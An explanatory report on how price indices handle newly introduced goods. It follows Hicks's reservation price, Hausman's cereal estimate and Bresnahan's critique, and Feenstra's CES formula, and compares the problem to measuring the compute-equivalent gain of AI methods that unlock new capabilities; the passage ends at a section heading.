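# The new-goods problem in price indices and the value of AI methods that unlock new abilities

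## Two measurements that lack an earlier price

A price index compares the cost of a set of goods, or of a standard of living, between two periods. Governments use price indices to measure inflation, to raise pensions and tax thresholds in line with it, and to work out how much of a rise in spending reflects more goods rather than higher prices. The calculation needs an earlier and a later price for every good, but a good that first goes on sale between the two periods has only the later one. Economists call this the new-goods problem. It can matter a great deal because a new product such as the telephone may change what an income can buy far more than any change in the price of bread.

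Researchers who measure progress in artificial intelligence (AI) face a gap that looks similar. They often rate a new technique by how many times more computation an older technique would need to do equally well. For some new techniques, no amount of computation seems to let the older one catch up, so there is no multiple to report. In 1940, the British economist John Hicks supplied the basis for a theory of how to handle the missing earlier price in economics. Whether that theory can also give a finite value to such an AI technique depends on what each calculation requires and exactly where it fails.

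### A price index from matched goods

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* handbook, the US Consumer Price Index (CPI) measures the average price change of a market basket of goods and services. Each item's price change is the ratio of its current price to its earlier price. The Bureau sets the index to 100 in a base period, so later values are percentages of the base.

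Take an invented household with the following purchases in two years.

| | Price, year 1 | Price, year 2 | Bought, year 1 | Bought, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loaf of bread | $2.00 | $2.20 | 100 | 80 |
| Train ticket | $5.00 | $4.50 | 20 | 16 |
| Month's hire of a video recorder | none | $13.00 | 0 | 4 |

The calculation at first leaves out the video recorder. In year 1 the household spends $200 on bread and $100 on train tickets, for a total of $300. The same loaves and tickets cost $220 and $90 in year 2, for a total of $310. Dividing 310 by 300 gives 1.033, so the index is 103.3. A weighted average of the price changes gives the same result. Bread took two thirds of the year 1 budget and its price rose by a factor of 1.10, while tickets took one third and fell to 0.90 of their old price.

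This is a matched-goods index, because every good in it has a price in both years. *Missing prices and quality adjustment*, a chapter of the International Monetary Fund's manual on consumer prices, explains that statisticians match goods so that they can compare the prices of like with like. The chapter lists new goods appearing and old ones disappearing among the complications that spoil the comparison.

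The video recorder does not change the index if the statistician keeps the basket of year 1 (economists call the result a Laspeyres index). The household hired no recorder in year 1, so the recorder adds nothing to the basket's cost at any price. The index stays at 103.3, even though the household has an option it did not have before.

The basket of year 2 does include the recorder (an index built on the later basket is a Paasche index). It costs $176 for bread, $72 for train tickets and $52 for the hire, $300 in all. At the prices of year 1, the bread and the tickets would have cost $240. To this the statistician must add four months of hire at a price that does not exist. As the IMF's *Producer Price Index Manual* points out, a new product has by definition no price in the period before its introduction. Writing x for the missing price, the index is

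100 × 300 / (240 + 4x).

Dropping the recorder from both sides gives 248/240, or an index of 103.3 again. With x at $15 the index is 100, meaning that prices overall have not changed. With x at $30 it is 83.3, and with x at $90 it is 50. The formula sets no upper limit on x, and as x grows the index approaches zero. An index of zero would literally mean that the cost of living had fallen to nothing, although the household still pays $300 a year.

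### Cost of living, demand and consumer surplus

Whether anything is missing depends on the purpose of the index. The IMF's *An introduction to CPI methodology* sets out the choice a statistical office has to make between aiming, in principle, for a cost-of-living index or a pure price index. A pure price index follows the cost of a given set of goods, so someone who wants only that can reasonably leave a recorder nobody could hire in year 1 out of the comparison.

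The Bureau of Labor Statistics, by contrast, defines a cost-of-living index as the spending needed to secure the base period's standard of living at today's prices, divided by what the base-period basket actually cost. For the invented household, the spending needed today is at most $310, because that sum buys the old basket. It is probably somewhat less, because the household could be just as content eating less bread and travelling more now that trains are cheaper. If it can also hire a video recorder, the figure may be lower still. Nobody can observe that figure directly, so the Bureau describes the CPI as only an approximation to a cost-of-living index. The economist Jerry Hausman, quoted in the National Research Council's *New Goods and New Outlets* (2002), explicitly included new goods in the definition. He said the index should measure how much more or less income a consumer needs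 to stay as well off, given new prices, new qualities and new products.

So the economist needs a demand curve to work out how much money the recorder is worth to the household. A demand curve shows the quantity buyers would take at each price, with price on the vertical axis and quantity on the horizontal one. Suppose the household hires the recorder for four months at $13 a month, and for one month fewer with each $4 increase in price, so that it hires none at $29. Consumer surplus is the amount buyers would have paid for a good beyond what they did pay. On the graph, it is the area under the demand curve and above the price, which here is a triangle four months wide and $16 high, or $32. The household pays $52 for the four months but would have paid up to $84 rather than go without.

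The $29 at which demand reaches zero is the reservation price, and it is the standard candidate for x. But the household's receipts show only one point on the demand curve, four months at $13. For an established good, the National Research Council explains, statisticians can look up the price that went with past sales. A new good had no past sales, so it has no earlier price to observe, and any price of $29 or more would have produced the same zero sales.

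If x is $29, the index is 300/356, or 84.3. This calculation prices all four months at $29, which implies a saving of four times $16, or $64. That is twice the consumer surplus, because the household would never have hired four months at $29. The missing price is therefore different from the value of the good, which depends on the whole demand curve between $13 and $29 and not only on the point where it ends.

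### Training compute and the compute-equivalent gain

A language model is a program that learns to predict text by training on a very large body of examples. Its training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that developers use to train it. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

The quality of the resulting model is usually measured by its score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions, or by its loss, which is how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) argues for loss, which he also calls perplexity, as the common yardstick between developers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) of Anthropic calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, the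 long first stage of training on general text. He adds that loss does not depend on the later stage, in which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code.

A scaling curve plots the best performance that a method reaches at each amount of training compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured scaling curves for the Transformer, the language model design on which current systems build, and the LSTM, an older design that takes in text one piece at a time. They trained small models of both kinds at a range of sizes and subtracted 1.9 from the loss, their estimate of the part that no model can remove. The remaining loss fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of −0.093 for the Transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times the compute therefore cut the remaining loss by about 19 percent for the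 Transformer and about 14 percent for the LSTM.

A researcher can use a scaling curve to separate the effects of more compute and better methods when both change at once. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated from OpenAI's published figures that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. A plot of loss over time does not show how much of that fall came from each cause. To find out, one has to estimate what loss the older method would have reached with the larger compute budget.

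The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) expresses this comparison as a single number. The definition used here comes from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023). The paper covers post-training enhancements, which are techniques that improve a model after its initial training, such as teaching it to use a web browser. The calculation has four steps.

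1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement. The training should be optimal, so that C is the least compute that achieves p.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained optimally with the same C, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide: the CEG is C′/C.

In their toy case, the enhancement improves performance by the same amount as a fivefold increase in training compute, so the CEG is 5. They chose compute as the common unit because scores on different benchmarks can't be converted into one another. Five percentage points on a mathematics test may represent a much larger or smaller improvement than five points on a test of general knowledge, whereas extra training compute tends to improve performance on both.

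Davidson and colleagues estimated the CEG for Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that its developers taught to call a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on benchmarks for mathematics, factual knowledge and questions about dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the CEG on those tests was above 20. This is a lower bound, because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and could only note which larger model Toolformer had beaten. On translation, the same enhancement gave no significant improvement, so the CEG was about 1. They warn that a CEG of 5 on one benchmark does not make an enhancement as useful overall as five times the compute, because more compute improves performance on nearly all tasks, while a tool such as a calculator helps only with some.

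Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, defines effective compute as the gain in compute efficiency multiplied by training compute. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the scaling curve of its 2025 methods, they would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to do as well. The efficiency gain is 10²⁶ divided by 3 × 10²⁵, or roughly 3, and the new model's effective compute, in terms of 2025 methods, is 10²⁶ FLOP. Davidson guesses that AI companies calculate their own efficiency gains this way.

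In the simplest account of effective compute, a new method shifts the whole scaling curve sideways by a constant factor. Epoch AI calls this oversimplified, and the measured curves support that view. Gundlach and colleagues found that the LSTM needed 7.9 times the Transformer's compute to reduce the remaining loss to 3.4, and 29 times to reduce it to 2.5. A CEG therefore applies only to a particular pair of methods at a particular level of performance. Within those limits, it is a finite number that anyone with enough computers can check.

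The choice of test also matters. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on combinations of the public recipes and public data collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. At a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, they attributed a 12.0-fold gain in compute efficiency to better data and a 3.7-fold gain to better model recipes. They scored the models on ten relatively easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. Easy tests are suitable for comparing recipes across years because even the oldest recipe can earn a meaningful score on them. Like bread and train tickets in a price index, they allow comparisons over time but don't capture the value of things that were previously unavailable.

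### When the older method never gets there

Step 3 assumes that a model without the enhancement reaches p* at some level of compute. Suppose that an older method's accuracy on a test rises with compute but levels off just below 60 percent, and that a new method scores 70 percent at C. A researcher can measure both p and p*, but there is no C′ to estimate, so the division in step 4 has no numerator.

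Davidson and colleagues encountered this problem with agents, programs that let a language model plan, store memories and act through other software. Some of the agents they surveyed carried out chemical syntheses or played Minecraft. A bare language model of any size can do neither, so they concluded that the CEG "is not meaningful" in such cases. They gave no estimate for many enhancements of this type. Gundlach and colleagues note the same edge case in their formal definition. If an algorithm's performance plateaus, the gain may be undefined at some levels because, informally, the algorithm would require "infinite" compute.

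The improvement is still real when this happens. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes two ways of thinking about algorithmic progress, as the compute saved in reaching a given capability or as the capability gained from a given amount of compute. In the example, capability rose from under 60 percent to 70 percent, but this gain can't be converted into an amount of compute saved.

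A capability-unlocking method enables an ability that older methods could not reach at any amount of compute. If we set C′ to infinity for such a method, every training run that used it would have infinite effective compute, regardless of the run's size. A method that let a model play Minecraft would score the same as one that let it run a chemistry laboratory, and no further discovery could raise the total.

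The same problem arose with x in the price index, where an unlimited entry drove the cost of living to zero. But the missing price depends on what buyers want, while C′ depends on what an older method can do, so the two may behave differently. No published work appears to apply economists' treatment of new goods to effective compute. The comparison is this report's own, and the authors named here made claims only about prices or about compute.

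Feenstra (1991), in *New goods and index numbers*, studied preferences with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), under which buyers' readiness to replace one good with another is the same at every price. The reservation price of a new good is then infinite, but he still obtained a price index of what he called "a very sensible form". At least in that case, an infinite entry in the calculation did not make the answer useless. This gives some reason to ask whether a missing or infinite price ever forces an infinite value and, if it does not, whether a method with no finite CEG on the task it unlocks can still have a finite value in units of compute.

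## The reservation price and the cereal estimate

Hicks arrived at the missing price by considering rationing. Suppose a wartime government limits a household to two ounces of butter a week, and the household would buy more at the shop's price. That price understates what a little more butter is worth to the household, so Hicks put a higher price into the index, the one at which the household would have chosen to buy just two ounces. A product that nobody sells yet can enter the index in the same way, as a ration of zero. Hausman (1996), in *Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition*, quotes Hicks's rule that such a product's price in the earlier period is the one that brings demand "from the whole community" to zero.

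In 1941 Erwin Rothbarth put the idea into mathematical form by defining virtual prices, the prices at which people would have chosen the quantities they actually consumed. For a freely available good, the virtual price is the shop price. For a rationed good it is higher, and for an unavailable good it is the reservation price.

This definition lets economists treat the arrival of a new good as a fall in price. They imagine that the good was always on sale, but at a price so high that nobody bought it, and that the price then dropped to what shops now charge. The two situations are equivalent for buyers, who are no worse off without a good than with one priced too high for anyone to buy. Hausman applies the same reasoning in *New Products and Price Indices*, where he argues that American regulators, by delaying voice messaging for about ten years, in effect set its price at the reservation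 level.

### From zero demand to a dollar value

Suppose a good sells for $10 and people buy 100 units. Its price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in quantity when the price rises by 1 percent, is −2. A $1 rise is 10 percent of the price, so it cuts sales by 20 percent, or 20 units. If the demand curve is a straight line, each further dollar cuts sales by another 20 units, and sales reach zero at $15, which is the reservation price.

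If the price then falls from $15 back to $10, a dollar at a time, each dollar off saves buyers a dollar on every unit they are buying at that stage.

| Price falls from | To | Average units bought during the fall | Gain to buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $14 | 10 | $10 |
| $14 | $13 | 30 | $30 |
| $13 | $12 | 50 | $50 |
| $12 | $11 | 70 | $70 |
| $11 | $10 | 90 | $90 |

The gains add up to a consumer surplus of $250, the area of a triangle 100 units wide and $5 high. The first dollar off the reservation price contributes only $10, and most of the surplus comes from the later price cuts, when people are buying a lot.

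The same result follows for any straight demand curve. Write p for the price, q for the quantity and ε for the size of the elasticity without its minus sign. A rise of one dollar reduces sales by εq/p units, so it takes a rise of p/ε dollars to remove all q of them. The reservation price is therefore p + p/ε. The triangle is q wide and p/ε high, which gives

consumer surplus = ½ × pq / ε.

Since pq is what buyers spend on the good, the surplus is half of spending divided by the size of the elasticity. Here that is half of $1,000 divided by 2, or $250. For the video recorder, with an elasticity of about −0.81 at $13, the formula gives the same $32 as before. Hausman (2002), in *Sources of Bias and Solutions to Bias in the CPI*, recommends this shortcut to statistical offices because it requires only the spending on a good and an estimate of its elasticity. A good with close substitutes has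 a high elasticity, since buyers switch when its price rises slightly, so the formula gives it a low value. With an elasticity of −4, the same $1,000 of spending would yield a surplus of $125.

The triangle needs refining because a buyer becomes slightly poorer as the price rises towards $15, and may buy less for that reason alone. To remove this effect, Hausman uses a compensated demand curve, which shows what people would buy at each price if they received just enough extra income to stay equally well off. He uses it to calculate y*, the income a person would need without the new good to be as well off as they are with it on an income of y. The cost-of-living index is y*/y. If our buyers have a combined income of $10,000 and the good is worth $250 to them, the index is 1.025, so doing without the good is like facing prices 2.5 percent higher. Hicks and Rothbarth had instead priced the whole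 later quantity at the reservation price, as in the earlier calculation with the recorder at $29. Hausman describes their method as approximately correct.

### A third kind of Cheerios

Nobody seems to have doubted this theory much, but the demand curve is hard to find, and according to Hausman, official statisticians did not try for more than fifty years. He used breakfast cereal to demonstrate the method because its makers launch so many new brands. Between 1980 and 1992 they added about 190 to the roughly 160 already on sale. They later withdrew more than 95 of the new brands, and only two of the 190 held more than 1 percent of the market by weight. Still, brands less than ten years old accounted for about a quarter of the cereal Americans ate.

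He picked one of these, Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, which General Mills launched in 1989. The company already sold plain Cheerios, its biggest brand, and Honey-Nut Cheerios, so a sceptic could reasonably expect another flavour to add almost nothing.

Hausman used supermarket checkout data from Nielsen, a market research company. The data give the weight sold and average price of each brand every week from January 1990 to August 1992 in seven metropolitan areas, a total of 959 observations per brand. Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios cost $3.48 a pound on average and made up about 1.6 percent of all cereal sales. The records begin after the brand's launch, so Hausman had no data on the market without it and had to infer the effect of its absence from price changes.

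There were more than a hundred cereal brands, so a model in which every price could affect every brand's sales would contain over ten thousand price effects. Hausman reduced the number by splitting the shopper's decision into three stages. First, a household decides how much cereal to buy, given cereal prices and its income. Next, it divides its cereal spending among adult, children's and family cereals, a grouping that the industry's marketing analysts use. Finally, it chooses among the brands within a group. The family group contained nine brands, including all three kinds of Cheerios.

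For the last stage he used the "almost-ideal demand system" of the economists Angus Deaton and John Muellbauer. It makes a brand's share of spending within its group depend on total spending in the group and on the logarithm of every brand's price:

share of brand i = aᵢ + bᵢ log(group spending / group price index) + the sum over all brands j of cᵢⱼ log(price of j).

Each pair of brands has its own coefficient c, so the data can show whether two brands are near-duplicates or hardly compete. With spending on family cereals held constant, a 1 percent rise in the price of Honey-Nut Cheerios raised sales of Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios by about 0.35 percent, and the same rise in the price of plain Cheerios raised them by about 0.24 percent. The own-price elasticity of Apple-Cinnamon, the new brand, was −2.17 after all three stages.

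These estimates were difficult because a shop that expects strong demand for a brand may charge more for it, and high prices then go together with high sales even though high prices put buyers off. To isolate the effect of price, an economist needs an instrument, which is something that moves the price for reasons unrelated to local demand. Hausman's instrument for a brand's price in one city was its price in the other cities. He reasoned that a price has three parts: the manufacturer's costs, which are the same nationwide; a fixed difference between cities, for instance in transport or wages; and temporary local events such as a store's promotion. If local events in Boston are unrelated to those in Chicago, the two cities' prices move together only because of the manufacturer's costs. The part of the Boston price that the Chicago price predicts is then unrelated to demand in Boston.

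To find the reservation price, Hausman raised the price in the fitted equations until the brand's share reached zero. The result ranged from about $6.00 to $7.50 across cities, and his best overall estimate was $7.14, about twice the actual price. The standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, was $1.33. The consumer surplus was $32,268 per city per week, with a standard error of $3,384. For the whole United States, that is about $78.1 million a year, or 31 cents a person.

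The uncertainty is about 19 percent of the estimated reservation price but only about 10 percent of the estimated surplus. Few people buy at prices close to the reservation price, so an error in it changes the surplus relatively little. If the shape of the demand curve is right, an economist can have a fair idea of what the good is worth even when quite unsure of the reservation price.

### From one brand to a price index

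Hausman's best-known figure, that the official index for cereal may be about 25 percent too high, rests on a much rougher calculation. The brand's reservation price was about $7.00 and its actual price was about $3.50, so the gap was 100 percent of the actual price. He multiplied that gap by the brand's share of about 1.6 percent and estimated that leaving out this one brand makes the cereal index about 1.5 percent too high. Brands introduced in the previous ten years made up about 25 percent of demand. If they all cost about as much as other cereals and had reservation prices twice their actual prices, leaving them out would make the index about 25 percent too high.

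Hausman concedes that these assumptions are perhaps unrealistic. Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios was one of the very few launches to win more than 1 percent of the market, so it is a poor guide to the other brands. The multiplication also follows Hicks and Rothbarth in applying the full price gap to every pound sold, which in effect sets the surplus equal to total spending on the brand. The weights, prices and shares he reports imply that shoppers in an average city spent roughly $70,000 a week on it, so his surplus estimate of $32,268 is about 46 percent of spending. Even if every new brand were as valuable for its size as Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, that estimate would imply an overstatement of about 12 percent.

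The first estimate holds the prices of other cereals fixed, but Hausman also calculated what might happen if General Mills adjusted its own. Once General Mills sells Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, it keeps some of the customers it would otherwise lose by raising the price of Honey-Nut Cheerios, so it can charge more for Honey-Nut. Assuming that each company sets its most profitable prices while taking its rivals' prices as given, he estimated that the launch let General Mills add about 1 cent a pound to plain Cheerios and 8 cents to Honey-Nut. Those increases would cost shoppers $4,605 per city per week. They reduce the net gain to $66.8 million a year, about 85 percent of the first estimate, and Hausman lowered his estimate of the index's overstatement from about 25 to about 20 percent.

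Timothy Bresnahan, a Stanford economist and an editor of the volume that published the study, rejected this adjustment in a comment printed in the same volume. Hausman had assumed that Kellogg and the other rivals kept their prices unchanged after the launch. A new competitor usually forces rivals to cut their prices, and Bresnahan expected this effect to be far more important than the one Hausman had measured. The price rise at General Mills was also doubtful, because the older Cheerios lose sales to the new brand and a higher price earns less when it applies to fewer boxes. Bresnahan showed that for a company with two products and straight demand curves, this effect exactly cancels the incentive to raise prices.

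Hausman also wrote later that a launch usually lowers the prices of substitutes and increases the gain to consumers. The 20 percent figure is therefore best read as an illustration of how a company's pricing can reduce the value of a new good, not as a more reliable version of the 25 percent figure.

### Advertising and prices in other cities

Bresnahan's more damaging objection was to using prices in other cities as the instrument. That works only if demand shocks are local, and he doubted this. A national advertising campaign, a fad, or the slow acceptance of a new brand can make a cereal more popular in Boston and Chicago at the same time. If shops in both cities respond by charging more, the Chicago price is correlated with demand in Boston, a correlation the instrument was supposed to avoid.

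He also worked out that the error would make the new brand look too valuable. Suppose a campaign raises sales by 10 percent while shops raise the price by 5 percent. An economist who does not know about the campaign will see sales rise with the price and conclude that buyers hardly mind paying more. The estimated elasticity will then be too small, and because the surplus is roughly proportional to one over the elasticity, the estimated surplus will be too large.

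Hausman had given a second reason to trust the estimates. If supermarkets set their prices in advance and do not adjust them to the week's demand, the prices cannot reflect that demand, whatever its source. Bresnahan answered that this would require the national shocks to be unforeseen, and retailers usually know about a big campaign before it starts. Hausman could also point to beer, where the same technique had produced elasticities of about −4.0 to −6.2 for individual brands. This is good evidence that the technique does not always find weak competition, but the beer estimates could also be too small in magnitude, so they don't show that −2.17 is right for this cereal.

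Most economists seem to have sided with Bresnahan on the size of the estimate. Nevo reports in his lecture slides, *Measurement of Consumer Welfare* (2012), that most of them find Hausman's numbers too high, though he asks, "are they really?" He names advertising as the main worry about the instrument and notes that the data had no information on it.

In the textbook chapter *Demand Estimation with IV*, Adams used a different method, with records from a Chicago supermarket chain. He described each cereal by features such as its fibre, sodium and package size. To learn how prices respond to demand, he compared shops in richer and poorer areas, then used a model of profit-seeking companies to work back to the demand curve. His estimate for the family-size box of Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, scaled up to the United States, was about $35 million a year, which is lower than Hausman's figure but of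 the same order. The estimate can't settle the dispute, because the coefficient it depends on was 0.30 with a standard deviation of about 1.0. Adams declines to defend his number against either man's.

### What a near-duplicate is worth

Disbelief in the estimate motivated the technical argument. Bresnahan called the cereal "surely a 'me, too' product" and asked how it could be such a poor substitute for existing cereals. A method that gives every new cereal a large value would be useless, and some demand models come close to doing that.

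Nevo explains the danger with an example from the economist Gérard Debreu. Half of a town's commuters drive to work and half take a red bus. The bus company then paints some of its buses blue, and nobody cares about the colour. A quarter of the commuters now take the red bus and a quarter the blue one, and nobody is better off. The logit model, a standard model of choice, treats the blue bus as a new option. If nothing else in the model changes, it predicts that a third of commuters will choose each option, and it implies a gain in welfare. This false gain disappears once a researcher refits the model to commuters' actual choices.

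Hausman's equations avoid this problem within the family group because they contain a separate coefficient for each pair of brands. If shoppers had regarded Apple-Cinnamon and Honey-Nut Cheerios as the same thing, a small price difference would have made most of them switch, and the estimated elasticity would have been very high. Bresnahan agreed that the specification had not produced the large surplus by assumption, which left the instrument as the possible source of error.

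In 2002 Hausman replied with an argument that did not rely on scanner data. Launching a brand typically costs a company between $30 million and $100 million, most of it sunk, so the company will launch only if it expects to earn the money back. If the demand curve were nearly flat, because buyers would switch to other brands after even a small price rise, the company could charge little more than its production cost and would never recover the launch cost.

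A company that maximises its profit on a single product sets its margin over production cost at 1/ε of the price, so its profit before launch costs is pq/ε. With a straight demand curve, consumer surplus is half that profit. In the worked example, the good would cost $5 to make, the profit would be $500 and the surplus $250. If the expected profit must cover the cost of the launch, the expected surplus is at least half that cost. Hausman called this the "invisible hand of imperfect competition".

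The argument makes it hard to believe that successful brands are worth nothing to their buyers, but it supports a much smaller number than $78.1 million a year. The company has to recover its launch costs over the whole life of the brand. Scaling up the spending per city in the same way as the surplus implies that Americans spent roughly $170 million a year on Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios. With a true elasticity of −6, near the top of Hausman's range for beer, the shortcut gives a surplus of about $14 million a year and a profit of about $28 million. A few years of that profit could pay for a launch. Hausman also allows an exception when an equally good and cheaper rival flattens the demand curve at the rival's price. He thinks this unlikely for branded goods, but it is close to what a sceptic means by a near-duplicate. The reply does not address national advertising, so Bresnahan's objection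 to the instrument still stands.

### Prices that no shop has charged

Even a perfect instrument could not reveal demand at $7.14, because no shop had charged that much. Cereal prices in the data varied by around 50 percent, and the last stretch of the demand curve comes from the equation Hausman chose, which extrapolates beyond the observed prices.

The share of the value that comes from the unseen part of the demand curve depends on the curve's shape. In the worked example, suppose shops had charged between $10 and $12. The price cuts within that range contribute $160 of the $250, so the data would cover nearly two thirds of the value. The remaining $90 rests on the assumption that demand continues in a straight line up to $15.

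Hausman responded by estimating a lower limit for the reservation price. Demand curves usually get steeper as the quantity shrinks, because the remaining buyers are the most attached to the product. If so, a straight line tangent to the curve at the actual price lies below it everywhere else and reaches zero demand at a lower price. For Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, such lines reached zero demand at between $5.55 and $5.94, with a standard error of about 15 cents. That is still about 65 percent above the actual price. The lower limit relies on the slope at prices people have paid, which is much safer than relying on the whole curve. But if national advertising has made demand look steeper than it is, the line is too steep as well, and the supposed lower limit may be too high.

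No similar method gives an upper limit. In the worked example, a demand curve with a constant elasticity of −2 passes through the same point with the same slope as the straight line, but gives a surplus of $1,000 instead of $250. Estimates from the cereal data show a similar spread.

| Demand curve for Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios | Reservation price per pound | Surplus per year |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, using the shortcut and an elasticity of −2.17 | $5.08 | about $39 million |
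| Hausman's almost-ideal demand system | $7.14 | $78.1 million |
| CES, as estimated by Hausman | infinite | about three times $78.1 million |

The first row applies the shortcut to spending of roughly $170 million a year. Hausman rejected the third row because CES preferences treat all brands as equally close substitutes, so Shredded Wheat would compete with Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios as closely as Honey-Nut Cheerios does. This is a good reason to prefer his own curve, but it concerns how brands compete at ordinary prices. We cannot tell from till records whether a few devoted buyers would still pay $20 a pound. The CES curve assumes that some demand remains at any price, but the surplus in the table is still finite.

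## An infinite reservation price with a finite gain

In the worked example, buyers took 100 units at $10 with an elasticity of −2, and a straight demand curve gave a surplus of $250. If the elasticity is instead −2 at every price, buyers take 10,000/p² units at price p, which means 100 units at $10, 25 at $20, one at $100 and a hundredth of a unit at $1,000. Demand shrinks as the price rises but never reaches zero, so the reservation price is infinite.

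CES preferences give a demand curve very close to this one for any good that takes up a small part of the budget. The size of its elasticity is σ, the elasticity of substitution. The surplus on this curve is the $1,000 mentioned earlier, which is finite even though the reservation price is infinite.

### Why the total stops growing

The $1,000 comes from adding up the gains from one price cut after another, as before, except that each cut now halves the price.

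| Price falls from | To | Gain to buyers |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $10 | $500 |
| $40 | $20 | $250 |
| $80 | $40 | $125 |
| $160 | $80 | $62.50 |

Each row adds half as much as the row above it, so the total approaches $1,000 but never passes it. A fall from $40 to $20 saves buyers twice as much per unit as a fall from $20 to $10, but at the higher prices they buy only a quarter as many units.

For other values of σ, doubling the price divides the quantity by 2^σ, so each gain is 2/2^σ times the one before. The gains shrink only if σ is greater than 1. In that case, integrating the demand curve from p to infinity gives

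consumer surplus = pq / (σ − 1).

Feenstra (2019), in *Measuring the Gains from Trade*, expresses the same result as a ratio of surplus to spending on the good, 1/(σ − 1). The shortcut for a straight-line demand curve with the same elasticity gave a surplus of pq/(2σ). The first surplus is 2σ/(σ − 1) times the second, so it is always more than twice as large. The table shows both for a good on which people spend $1,000.

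| σ | Surplus, straight line | Surplus, constant elasticity | Ratio | Part of the constant-elasticity surplus from prices above twice the actual price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $333 | $2,000 | 6 | 71% |
| 2 | $250 | $1,000 | 4 | 50% |
| 3 | $167 | $500 | 3 | 25% |
| 5 | $100 | $250 | 2.5 | 6% |
| 10 | $50 | $111 | 2.2 | 0.2% |

The last column shows how much the surplus depends on the infinite part of the curve. If nobody would pay more than double the actual price, the surplus would be halved with σ at 2, but only 6 percent smaller with σ at 5. In the second case, the constant-elasticity surplus would still be more than twice the straight-line one, because most of the difference comes from prices below double the actual price. For example, at 20 percent above the actual price, sales have already fallen to zero on the straight line but are still at 40 percent of their original level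 on the constant-elasticity curve.

### A correction that needs two numbers

A price index has to cope with many goods at once, some of them new and some with changing prices. Feenstra (1994), in *New Product Varieties and the Measurement of International Prices*, published the formula that economists now generally use for CES preferences. It starts from the least a household must spend to reach a given standard of living, which under these preferences is proportional to

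(b₁p₁^(1−σ) + b₂p₂^(1−σ) + …)^(1/(1−σ)).

Each good has one term in the sum, where p is the good's price and b reflects how much the household likes the good. A good's share of the household's spending is its term divided by the sum.

If an unavailable good is given an infinite price, its term in the sum is zero for any σ above 1. With σ at 2, for example, the term is b/p, which falls to zero as p goes to infinity. The sum over the other goods is still finite and positive, so the price index is finite too.

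To get the correction, suppose the old goods' prices do not change and no good disappears. Let A be the sum of the old goods' terms and N the sum of the new goods' terms.

1. Before the new goods arrive, the cost of the standard of living is proportional to A^(1/(1−σ)).
2. Afterwards it is proportional to (A + N)^(1/(1−σ)).
3. Dividing the second by the first gives (A/(A + N))^(1/(σ−1)).
4. A/(A + N) is the old goods' share of later spending. If the new goods take a share s, it equals 1 − s.

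The cost of living therefore changes by the factor

(1 − s)^(1/(σ−1)).

The formula contains neither the reservation price nor the b's, so an economist needs only the new goods' share of spending, s, which is in the sales records, and an estimate of σ. If the buyers in the worked example have $10,000 to spend and spend $1,000 of it on the new good, s is 0.1. With σ at 2, their cost of living falls to 0.9 times what it was. Without the good they would need $11,111 to be as well off, so it is worth $1,111 to them. This is a little more than the $1,000 from the demand curve because, in the formula, buyers are compensated as the price rises and spend some of the compensation on the good.

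When goods also disappear, a ratio replaces 1 − s. The ratio is the share of later spending that goes to goods sold in both periods, divided by the same goods' share of earlier spending. If new brands take 10 percent of sales and the brands they replace had also taken 10 percent, the ratio is 1 and the correction is zero. A manufacturer that replaces one product with another therefore adds nothing to measured welfare if the new product sells no better than the old one.

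Feenstra wanted to apply the correction to US import statistics. Economists often estimated that US imports rose much faster than US incomes. He suspected that this was partly because import price indices left out new foreign varieties and so missed a fall in the effective price. When he corrected the indices for six manufactured goods, the new varieties explained some of the faster import growth, but not all of it.

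### Goods that nobody can do without

The formula is very sensitive to σ when σ is close to 1. The invented household with the video recorder spent $52 of its $300 on hiring the machine, so s is about 17 percent. The price index for bread and train tickets was 103.3, and the Sato-Vartia index, which is normally used with CES preferences, gives the same figure. Multiplying it by the correction gives very different overall indices for the same household receipts: 97.0 if σ is 4, 85.4 if σ is 2, 39.9 if σ is 1.2, and 2.3 if σ is 1.05.

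At σ = 1 the index reaches zero. People spend a fixed share of their budget on the good at any price, so each doubling of the price in the surplus calculation adds the same amount, and the total has no limit. When σ is below 1, each doubling adds more than the last. An infinite price then makes the good's term in the sum infinite, so no income could have bought the later standard of living before the good arrived. Economists call such a good essential, and food as a whole is a plausible case.

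This conclusion is absurd for a video recorder, since people lived without one for a very long time. An elasticity below 1 in magnitude at the prices shops charge does not by itself make a good essential. The recorder's elasticity was about −0.81 at $13, yet on a straight demand curve it was worth only $32, because buyers on such a curve become more sensitive to price as it rises. The value is infinite only if the low elasticity persists at every price, and sales records cannot establish that. An infinite value may still be right for some new goods, such as a drug that cures a fatal infection, since a patient might accept no sum of money in its place.

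### Two new brands of orange juice

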